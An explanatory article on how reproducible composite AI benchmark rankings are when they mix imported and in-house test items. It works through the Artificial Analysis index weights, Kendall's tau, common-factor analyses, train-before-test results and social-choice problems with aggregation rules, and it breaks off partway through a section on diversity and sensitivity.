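# Reproducibility of composite AI benchmark rankings that mix imported and in-house test items

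## What a composite ranking is and what it means to run it again

A composite ranking orders AI models by one number that combines their scores on several test sets. Public bodies ranked countries this way on innovation, competitiveness or sustainable development long before language models existed. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out steps that apply to AI with little change: decide what to measure, select indicators, put them on a common scale, weight and combine them, then test how robust the result is.

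A score in an AI ranking exists only after somebody runs a model on a test, whereas most country statistics exist before anyone ranks countries by them. The compiler (the person or body that assembles the composite and chooses its parts and weights) often writes some of the tests as well. Many AI leaderboards therefore mix imported items, taken from someone else's test set, with in-house items, which the compiler wrote or commissioned. Whether such a ranking is reproducible depends on how much the order of models changes when somebody runs the tests again, and running them again can mean several different things.

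### From single items to one number

An item is a single question, prompt or task. Some items are exam questions with short answers, and others are jobs with several steps. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which the software company Zapier keeps for its test of office automation, shows one sample task in full. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) has to mark a sales deal as won and notify the right team. Six checks then inspect the records of a small simulated company. They all pass only if the agent closed the right deal, wrote to two correct addresses and sent nothing to three wrong ones.

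A component is one test set inside the composite, together with the rule that turns results on its items into a score. The commonest rule is pass@1, the share of items that a model gets right at the first attempt; where the tester runs every item several times, pass@1 is the average over those attempts. Compilers usually group components into categories such as coding or science. The composite is then a weighted mean of weighted means:

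Composite = W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + WₙSₙ

Each W is a category weight, the share of the composite that the compiler assigns to one group of components, and the category weights add up to 1. Each S is the model's score in that category, which comes from its component scores s in the same fashion:

S = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₘsₘ

The weights v inside a category also add up to 1. Since every step is an addition, a high score in one category can offset a low score in another, and two models with quite different abilities can get the same total.

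### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons of them, updated its Intelligence Index to version 5.0.1 in November 2026. The company describes the index as a useful synthesis that, like any metric, has limits and may not suit every purpose. The index has nine components in four categories, each weighted at 25%.

| Category | Component | What the model does | Who wrote the items | Items | Runs per item | Weight |
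|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for multi-week business projects | Artificial Analysis | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out office workflows across several apps | Zapier | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long professional documents | Surge AI | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real open-source programs | Cognition | 132 | 3 | 15% |
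| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes software tasks in a command-line terminal | Stanford researchers, the Laude Institute and volunteers | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes research workflows in a terminal | Stanford researchers and scientists elsewhere | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | The CritPt team | 40 | 5 | 10% |
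| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts, or admits to not knowing them | Artificial Analysis | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert exam questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The weights within a category follow from the last column. Science, for instance, is 60% Terminal-Bench-Science and 40% CritPt. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on CritPt at its highest effort setting. Its Science score was therefore 0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8. Science makes up a quarter of the total score, so it contributed almost 15 of the model's 58 points.

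Figures from Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language-model architectures show the last step of the calculation, which averages the four category scores. For Mistral Large 4, the gallery lists 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. Their mean is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Artificial Analysis fixes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index, but the rating on its public page can change afterwards. An outsider who recomputes the index from published component scores may therefore miss the official total without having made a mistake.

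AA-Briefcase produces a rating rather than a percentage. AI judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria and compare it with another model's work on the same task. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the type of scale used in chess, then subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led the component in October with a rating of 1812, scores 65.6% after this conversion. A lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the composite, but would add 1.5 if the company divided by 1,000 instead.

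A component's weight does not depend on how many items it has. AA-Omniscience supplies 3,000 of the 5,156 items, or 58%, but accounts for only 15% of the index. One CritPt physics problem accounts for 0.25% of the index, 25 times as much as one HLE-Diamond exam question, which accounts for 0.01%.

In-house sets carry 30% of the weight, split equally between AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. AutomationBench-AA is imported despite the "AA" in its name, because Zapier wrote its tasks. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private, meaning that the public cannot see the tasks or their answers. FrontierCode and the CritPt subset are also imported and private, so private material carries 60% of the index's weight even though only 30% is in-house.

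The index ranks each model at a particular setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, a wider gap than the one between the leader and most of its rivals near the top. The model ranked first overall also leads only some of the components. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine, and five other models led the remaining six.

### Repeat run, re-implementation, recomposition

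A repeat run puts the same items through the same code with the same settings. Scores still vary, because language models choose their words partly at random. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), the paper that introduced Zapier's test, reports that the variation between runs is typically within 1%. Its first leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6%, based on a single run each. If the 1% means one percentage point, a second run could well have reversed their order.

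Running a benchmark again on the same tasks can show whether the ranking stays the same when nothing about the test changes, which is a minimum requirement for any ranking. Further trials average out the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in which tasks were chosen. *AssetForge* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for business agents, reports three trials on AutomationBench's 600 public tasks and notes that these are the same tasks run three times, not 1,800 distinct ones. A model that happens to suit those 600 tasks will do well in every trial, and a biased grader will make the same mistake each time.

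Outsiders often cannot do even this much. Anyone can run the 600 public AutomationBench tasks, but Zapier scores its leaderboard on the private ones, which Shepard and Salimans made harder with additional techniques so that developers could not train towards a few known kinds of difficulty. A public-set score therefore comes from different items than a leaderboard score, however closely someone copies the procedure.

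A re-implementation keeps the items but changes the prompt, the scoring rule, the grader or the agent software. For example, Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, sends each PDF file straight to the model provider's own document reader and uses a Gemini model as judge. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks but extracts the text itself, adds page images for models that can read them, and uses a GPT model as judge. It warns that its scores and Surge AI's are "not directly comparable".

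For AutomationBench, the scoring rule differs. Zapier counts a task as done only if every check passes. Artificial Analysis gives credit for the share of objectives the agent completed, but no credit if the agent broke a guardrail, which is a check against doing harm along the way. In the sales deal example, an agent that closes the right deal and notifies the executive team but forgets the support team would get no credit under Zapier's rule and two thirds of the credit under Artificial Analysis's. If it also wrote to one of the wrong addresses, it would get no credit under either rule.

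The gap in scores is large. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 78% in Artificial Analysis's October results. Zapier's leaderboard also uses 657 held-out tasks from the same version of the test, and lists only the top two models in each of six business areas. Gemini 4 Argon appears in three of them, with 58% in sales, 45% in support and 39% in human resources. A stricter scoring rule lowers every model's score, but it changes the order only if it lowers some scores more than others, for instance those of models that often finish most of a job but seldom all of it.

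A re-implementation can show how much of a ranking's order depends on the implementation rather than the items, but not which implementation is right. Establishing that requires checking the graders themselves, as Artificial Analysis did when it validated its current grading model for HLE-Diamond against human judgement on two other test sets. Compilers also sometimes re-implement their own rankings. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several graders and reported slightly higher scores, with rankings that "remain largely consistent". The change from version 5.0 to 5.0.1 was a regrading of CritPt.

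Recomposition means recalculating the ranking with components or items added, dropped or reweighted. Changing the weights requires only the component scores and some arithmetic, with no new runs, so it takes the least work of the three and is the most open to outsiders. Recomposition is standard practice in the older field of composite indicators. The OECD handbook treats uncertainty and sensitivity analysis as a separate step, and it ranks countries on a Technology Achievement Index under several weighting methods and again after removing two indicators. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in an earlier review, recommend sensitivity analysis because a poorly built composite can support a misleading conclusion that no longer holds when its construction changes.

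A recomposition shows how much the order depends on the compiler's choices. It takes the component scores as given, so any errors in them remain in the new ranking. Adding a component takes much more work than reweighting because every model has to be run on the new test. Six days after version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index appeared, Raschka could find a total for 15 of the 87 gallery models that had a page on the company's site.

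### Kendall's tau

Anyone who has run a ranking again needs a way to state how much the new order resembles the old one. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of models. Take every possible pair, count those that stand in the same order in both rankings, subtract those that have switched, and divide by the number of pairs:

tau = (pairs kept − pairs reversed) ÷ all pairs

Four models W, X, Y and Z make six pairs. Suppose the first ranking puts them in the order W, X, Y, Z.

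| Second ranking | Pairs kept | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| X, W, Y, Z | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| W, X, Z, Y | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Z, W, X, Y | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X, W | 0 | 6 | −1 |

The share of pairs that kept their order is (tau + 1) / 2, so a tau of 0 means that half the pairs kept their order, and a tau of 0.8 means that nine in ten did.

The second and third rows have the same tau, but one has a new leader and the other has only a swap at the bottom. Tau can be more misleading in long rankings. Forty models make 780 pairs, so if only the top two change places, tau is still 0.997. A high tau is good evidence that the order as a whole is stable, but very weak evidence about which model comes first, which is often what people look up a leaderboard to find out. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps, so a swap between two models a tenth of a point apart counts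 as much as one between models ten points apart.

### Two models and a thousand items

A small change can alter the order of a composite ranking, as an invented example shows. The ranking uses 1,000 items, 600 imported and 400 in-house. Model A scores 90% on the imported items and 50% on the in-house ones, while Model B scores 84% and 58%.

| | Imported items (600) | In-house items (400) | Pooled by item | Averaged by source |
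|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% (540 correct) | 50% (200 correct) | 74.0 | 70 |
| Model B | 84% (504 correct) | 58% (232 correct) | 73.6 | 71 |

If the compiler pools all the items and counts correct answers, Model A has 740 and Model B 736, so A leads by 74.0 to 73.6. If the compiler scores each source separately and takes the plain average of the two scores, B leads by 71 to 70. In the formula, pooling weights the imported items 0.6 and the in-house items 0.4, their shares of the thousand, whereas averaging by source weights each 0.5. Both rankings use the same model runs and the same marking, so the difference is entirely a recomposition. Because there is only one pair of models and its order reverses, tau between the two rankings is −1.

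Both procedures are reasonable. Pooling gives every item equal weight, which makes sense if the items are all samples of the same thing. Averaging by source keeps a large test set from outweighing a small one just because it has more items. The Artificial Analysis weights follow this principle. Without them, AA-Omniscience would determine more than half of the index because it has so many questions.

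### Rival views of what the order is worth

People who work with such rankings disagree about how worrying a case like this is. Some see it as an oddity that arises when models' scores are close. They argue that most tests of AI models draw largely on a common ability, and that models with more of it do better on nearly all of them, so the order is dependable however one combines the scores. Others argue that the aggregation rule determines the order. In their view, models differ in what they are good at and no fact about them settles what the weights should be, so whoever picks the rule has a large influence on which model ranks first.

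Others argue that the ranking should rest on private items, because a developer can train on public ones, by accident or on purpose. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it shifted weight to held-out test sets in September to prevent gaming. Some would replace the single rank with a profile of scores for each model. Saisana and Tarantola took a more moderate position on country indicators, advising readers to use a composite only together with its parts, and Raschka prints four category scores next to each total. The first AutomationBench results suggest why a profile appeals. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0.3 points apart, but Shepard and Salimans found that each failed about 70% of the tasks the other had solved.

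## The view that a common ability makes composite rankings dependable

Defenders of composite rankings argue that averaging many imperfect tests cancels much of the error in each. They also argue that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the models have a real order that the average can approximate.

### Averaging the errors of components

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the statistical argument with mathematics tests. Any one test may have wrong answer keys or leaked questions, but by the law of large numbers, many separate measurements should improve the estimate of mathematical ability.

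Suppose that each component score is the model's true score plus an error, and that the errors on different components are unrelated. The variance of the composite's error is then

Variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₘ²σₘ²

Here w is a component's weight in the composite and σ is the standard deviation of its error, roughly the error's typical size. The weights are fractions, so their squares are much smaller than the weights. If all m components have equal weights and equally large errors, the composite's typical error is σ/√m, so it is half that of a single component when there are four components and a third when there are nine.

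The Artificial Analysis index weights its nine components unequally, but this adds little error. The squares of the weights add up to 0.125, so if each component had a typical error of 4 points, the index's typical error would be 4 × √0.125 = 1.41 points, compared with 1.33 under equal weights.

When components share errors, the variance becomes σ²[q + ρ(1 − q)], where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two components and q is the sum of the squared weights. Adding components reduces q but does not change ρ. The next table applies this formula to two models whose true scores differ by 2 points on every component, assuming that errors are normally distributed and independent between the models.

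| Basis of the ranking | Typical error of a model's score | Chance that the better model ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 4.0 | 64% |
| Nine components, unrelated errors | 1.4 | 84% |
| Nine components, errors correlated at 0.25 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Any number of components, errors correlated at 0.25 | at least 2.0 | at most 76% |

Like a stricter scoring rule, a shared error changes the order only if it affects some models more than others. For instance, agent software that mishandles one model's output format may lower that model's score on many components. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that Artificial Analysis runs every model under a single harness (the software that administers the tests), which makes scores comparable across providers. But a flaw in that harness could affect many components at once, both imported and in-house.

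### The first principal component

The empirical argument starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Analysts usually rescale the columns first so that Elo ratings and percentages, for example, have the same average and spread.

With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a chart. If models that score well on one also tend to score well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a line along its length captures most of the differences between models. That line is the first principal component. With more benchmarks, the chart has more dimensions, but the first component is still the single direction along which the models differ most. A model's position on it is a weighted sum of its scores.

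The usual summary is the share of all variation along this line. For K benchmarks with an average correlation of r, it is roughly (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give about 8%, and twelve perfectly correlated ones 100%. Zhu studied twelve components of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of about 81%. The measured share was 79.4%.

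Other collections of scores give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), also using data from Artificial Analysis, reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and notes that the figure for human mental tests is typically 40–60%. In *benchmark correlations*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It gives this as its reason for building a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These benchmarks mainly test capability, and safety tests may not behave the same way.

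A dominant component matters for reproducibility because, if the first component explained all the variation in scores and every benchmark counted positively in it, all benchmarks would rank the models identically. Any set of positive weights would then produce the same ranking, so the compiler's choices could affect only the scores.

But a high share does not establish that the component is an ability. An error that lowers one model's scores on every test also makes the tests agree, so it adds to the first component just as a real weakness would. Kearns makes the related complaint that principal components take no account of measurement error. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from the claim that one underlying capacity causes it. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and later models tend to be better at everything, so their scores could rise together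 without any single mechanism.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Rankings on individual benchmarks differ more than one might expect from these shares. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and computed Kendall's tau for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement was barely higher between benchmarks on the same subject, with a tau of 0.55 for the two mathematics tests.

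Agreement does vary with the models and benchmarks that researchers choose. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 11 models to compare 15 benchmarks with others in the same domain, and found average taus between 0.52 and 0.79.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call training on the test task. Developers know what kinds of task evaluators use, and prepare their models for them to different degrees. This differs from contamination because developers can train a model on multiple-choice science questions without using any from the test. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares it to an exam for which some students happen to have covered the material in earlier courses, so that marks reflect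 both ability and prior study.

The remedy, train-before-test, is to prepare every model equally. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all 61 finished models, training them a little further on the benchmark's training examples, which are separate from the test items. They ran five passes through the examples at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, which they then scored on the test items.

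| | Models as they came | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau, all 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau of NQ-Open, a factual question test, with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Share of the first component, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| Share of the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

A tau of 0.76 means that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Random noise in the test scores does not explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, average agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77, and on benchmarks with more than 2,000 test items it rose from 0.51 to 0.80. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a much lighter form of preparation, raised the average only to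 0.61.

The first component is also easy to interpret, because a model's score on it rises with pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in the model's main training. Compute depends on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training text. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, comes last, and the two largest Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion, come first. Zhang notes in *Why LLM Benchmarking is Broken and How to Fix It* that every benchmark counts positively in the component, so a model that scores higher on it tends to do better on all of them.

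Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had created the common order by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after it with an average tau of 0.78. This is good evidence that the order existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction training, which tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting general text.

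The choice of benchmarks somewhat affected the results. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. They dropped another because its direct ranking ran opposite to those of nearly all the others, apparently because of an unusual prompt. It is unknown whether equal training would have made the rankings on those six agree with the rest.

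In the two-model example from the first section, Model A scores 90% on imported items and 50% on in-house items, Model B scores 84% and 58%, and their order depends on the compiler's rule. Equal preparation could settle that order. If A's lead on the imported items came entirely from practice with that type of question, and equal training raises B to 90% there without changing the other scores, B leads by 77.2 to 74.0 with pooled items and by 74 to 70 with the average by source. If instead B's lead on the in-house items came from practice, and training raises A to 58% there, A leads by 77.2 to 73.6 and by 74 to 71. Both rules give the same order in each case, but the original scores are not enough to determine which case is true.

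Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect with a different method. They gave each model one example with its answer, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, which had conflicted, became much more alike, so the agreement does not depend on one method of preparation.

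### Potential and performance as released

A public leaderboard ranks models as their developers released them. Train-before-test ranks what Zhang and colleagues call potential, the performance a model can reach after adaptation. For someone who will use a model without further training, good preparation for a task is part of what makes the model useful, and train-before-test leaves it out of the comparison. The figure of 0.76 is thus no evidence that existing leaderboards order models dependably, because they test models as released, the condition for which the study found 0.52.

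Zhang and colleagues largely accept the distinction. They recommend using train-before-test alongside direct evaluation, which they consider useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. They also argue that potential matters to more people than one might think, because many organisations adapt models before using them and no benchmark matches an application exactly. Their defence of the method is fair, but it supports a different kind of ranking from the one most compilers publish.

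Averaging may preserve part of the argument for ordinary leaderboards. If one model is well prepared for one component and a second model for another, these advantages act like unrelated errors and partly cancel. They do not cancel if a developer prepares its model for exam questions or coding agents in general, because the advantage then recurs in many components. Wang and Heckel compared a mathematics model with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results. After equal alignment, the gap nearly vanished, and it was small across four mathematics benchmarks. A composite of such benchmarks could have ranked the versions largely by preparation.

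A ranking of models by potential also holds only for a given amount and kind of training. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on four different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the set. *No Second Run* (2026) measures how much a model's score rises with each tenfold increase in training examples and reports that a model that starts lower but learns faster can eventually overtake one that starts higher. Traditional benchmark scores cannot stand in for potential either. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that these scores correlate only weakly with performance after training for a particular domain.

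Fine-tuning also poses a practical problem, because it requires access to a model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service, and some commercial providers do not make this easy. Zhang and colleagues reply that "the problem is with the model provider", and that such a standard would give companies a reason to provide access. They answer the objection that the method costs too much by saying that fewer benchmarks would be enough, since a ranking on one also holds on the others. They concede that many benchmarks no longer come with training data and ask future creators to supply it.

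These replies do not help someone who has to rank closed models now. The study's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and its benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, whereas the Artificial Analysis index consists largely of long agent tasks and private items. Wang and Heckel's method needs no training set, but it still uses the test questions to change the model's weights.

### Models of similar size and age

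A common factor is easy to find among models that differ widely in ability. Suppose that a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and that general ability has three times the standard deviation of each specific skill across models. The two sets of scores then have a correlation of 0.9 and, if the ability and skills are normally distributed, a tau of 0.71. In a narrower group of models, where general ability and each specific skill have the same standard deviation, the correlation drops to 0.5 and tau to 0.33, even though the benchmarks are the same.

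Zhang and colleagues report this pattern in their data. They grouped models by size, with at least five in each group, and recalculated the average agreement between benchmarks.

| Parameters (billions) | Tau, models as they came | Tau after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
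| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training improves agreement in every group, but among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still put only 64% of pairs in the same order. Agreement also varies with the range of compute within a model family. The largest Pythia model used about 170 times as much pre-training compute as the smallest, and the family reaches a tau of 0.88 after equal training. The Yi models differ less than twofold in compute and reach only 0.30. Zhang and colleagues say lower agreement at equal size is expected, because grouping by size removes differences in compute, the main thing that separates the models. This explains the result, but it also means the objection holds for close competitors. The groups are small, so the individual figures are rough.

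Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, so researchers have used release date instead. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the leading factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the uncertainty range includes no fall at all. Krakauer made the same kind of correction on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* explains, as a caution about its own figures, that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

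Much common variation remains after these corrections, so the general factor doesn't only reflect progress over time. It is less clear whether the factor is shrinking among recent models. On a four-benchmark set, Krakauer found that its share of the variation was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released in September 2024 or later, but the later group has only four models. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely along an axis that tracks release date, and that a buyer choosing between current models should compare those from the same period.

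A common factor also preserves the order of two models better when their scores are further apart. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a system that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the available scores. Its predictions correctly ordered 88.0% of pairs that were at least two points apart on a benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. Both groups include pairs with much larger gaps, so the success rate is probably lower for models only two points apart.

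## The view that the order is a product of the aggregation rule

When models are close, one often leads on some components and trails on others, so a composite needs a rule for trading off the results. Critics of composite rankings argue that this rule determines the order. Their argument comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into one collective decision. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to AI by treating models as candidates, components as voters who rank them, and the compiler's formula as the electoral system.

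Different electoral systems can produce different winners from the same ballots, and different aggregation rules can likewise produce different rankings from the same test results. In the two-model example from the first section, Model B (84% on imported items, 58% on in-house ones) leads Model A (90% and 50%) when the compiler averages by source. Suppose that the 600 imported items consist of two test sets of 300, and that each model scores the same on both. If the compiler averages these two sets and the in-house set, A leads by 76.7 to 75.3, because imported items now make up two thirds of the score. A also leads if the compiler ranks the models by how many test sets each one wins.

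### Averaging scores and averaging ranks

Zhang and Hardt distinguish two families of rules. Cardinal rules combine the scores, usually by averaging them, as the Artificial Analysis index does. Ordinal rules use only the models' order on each component.

The best-known ordinal rule in AI is the mean win rate. For each component, the compiler works out what share of its opponents a model beats, then averages the shares:

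Mean win rate = average over components of (opponents beaten ÷ all opponents)

If there are no ties, this produces the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot. Pairwise majority, another ordinal rule, compares models two at a time and ranks the one that leads on more components higher.

Ordinal rules are attractive because components often have different units. It makes no sense to add a percentage, an Elo rating and a time in seconds, but each one ranks the models. Ordinal rules also prevent a single component with very large gaps between scores from dominating the result.

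### How weak models can reverse two strong ones

Under the mean win rate, unlike under averaged scores, adding models can change the order of those already ranked, which is a weakness. In the table, the compiler first ranks only Models A and B on the three test sets, then adds two weaker models, C and D.

| | Imported set 1 | Imported set 2 | In-house set | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
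|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 50 | 76.7 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B | 84 | 84 | 58 | 75.3 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Model C | 70 | 70 | 55 | 65.0 | – | 4/9 |
| Model D | 60 | 60 | 52 | 57.3 | – | 1/9 |

With only models A and B, A wins on the two imported sets and B wins on the in-house set, so A leads by 2/3 to 1/3. When models C and D are added, A beats all three opponents on each imported set and none on the in-house set, so its mean win rate is still (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. B beats two of its three opponents on each imported set and all three on the in-house set, so its mean win rate rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 7/9. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. This happens because C and D fall between A and B on the in-house set, so B ranks three places above A there instead of one.

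Real models show the same effect. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results from Stanford University's HELM project on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of answer. In 44 subjects, they found that adding one particular model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15. In world history, that model was a Llama 2 model less accurate than any of the 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models that had ranked below it.

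A ranking by mean win rate depends on which models are included as well as on the tests. Someone who repeats the runs exactly but leaves out a few models near the bottom may get a different leader.

### Arrow's theorem

A better ordinal rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no way of combining rankings into one overall ranking can meet four modest conditions at once. Zhang and Hardt restate them for benchmarks:

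- No dictator: there is no single component whose order always prevails, whatever the results on the others.
- Pareto efficiency: if one model beats another on every component, it also ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on which of them is ahead on each component, and not on how any other model does.
- Universality: the rule works for every possible combination of component rankings.

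Every ordinal rule therefore fails at least one condition. A ranking that follows one component and ignores the rest has a dictator. The mean win rate breaks independence, as the example of Models C and D showed. Pairwise majority keeps independence because it compares only two models at a time, but it may not produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's formal logic questions.

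| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others, so no order agrees with all three comparisons. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

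Arrow's theorem shows that, for any ordinal rule, some set of results will produce problems. It does not show how often real results do so, and it does not cover rules that average scores.

### Why averaging scores escapes the theorem

An average takes into account how far apart the models' scores are, which a ranking discards. The averages of models A and B do not depend on the scores of models C and D, so C and D cannot change the order of A and B. Averaging does violate Arrow's independence condition as literally stated, because a change in the margins can change the order of two models even if the winner of each component stays the same. But most people would want larger margins to count for more.

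Averaging A's 6-point lead on the imported items against B's 8-point lead on the in-house ones assumes that a point is worth the same on both. Zhang and Hardt note that progress may be easier on one task than on another even if both report percentages, in which case an average gives too much credit for gains on the easier task. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, add that averaging lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another, which is not always what a user wants.

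The choice of unit can change the order. Suppose the compiler averages by source but reports in-house results on a scale from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100. The in-house scores become 25 for A and 29 for B, and A now leads by 57.5 to 56.5, whereas B led by 71 to 70 on the original scale. The new scale does not change the order within any component, but it affects the overall order in the same way as halving the in-house weight. Item response theory, which estimates item difficulty and model ability together, is one attempt to find comparable units.

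Some compilers avoid choosing a unit by rescaling each component so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. The order of two models can then depend on the other models' scores. If the third entrant scores 60% on the imported items and 50% on the in-house ones, B leads A by 0.90 to 0.50. If it scores 84% and 10% instead, A leads B by 0.92 to 0.50. The Artificial Analysis index mostly avoids this problem because its conversions are fixed, and a model's AA-Briefcase rating is also fixed once the model has entered the index.

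### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how unstable existing rankings are, and whether the instability comes from mixing dissimilar tasks. They defined two measures, diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is the extent to which the tasks in a benchmark rank the models differently. It is 1 minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which measures agreement among several rankings, so it is 0 if all tasks give the same order and close to 1 if the orders are random. Sensitivity is the most they could alter the final ranking by making changes they consider irrelevant.

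For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt introduced an irrelevant change by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models on that task in equal proportion and does not change their order. They used an optimisation program to look for the mixture of noise across tasks that changed the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top 20% of models on their own, then searched for the subset of weaker models whose addition reordered the top models most.

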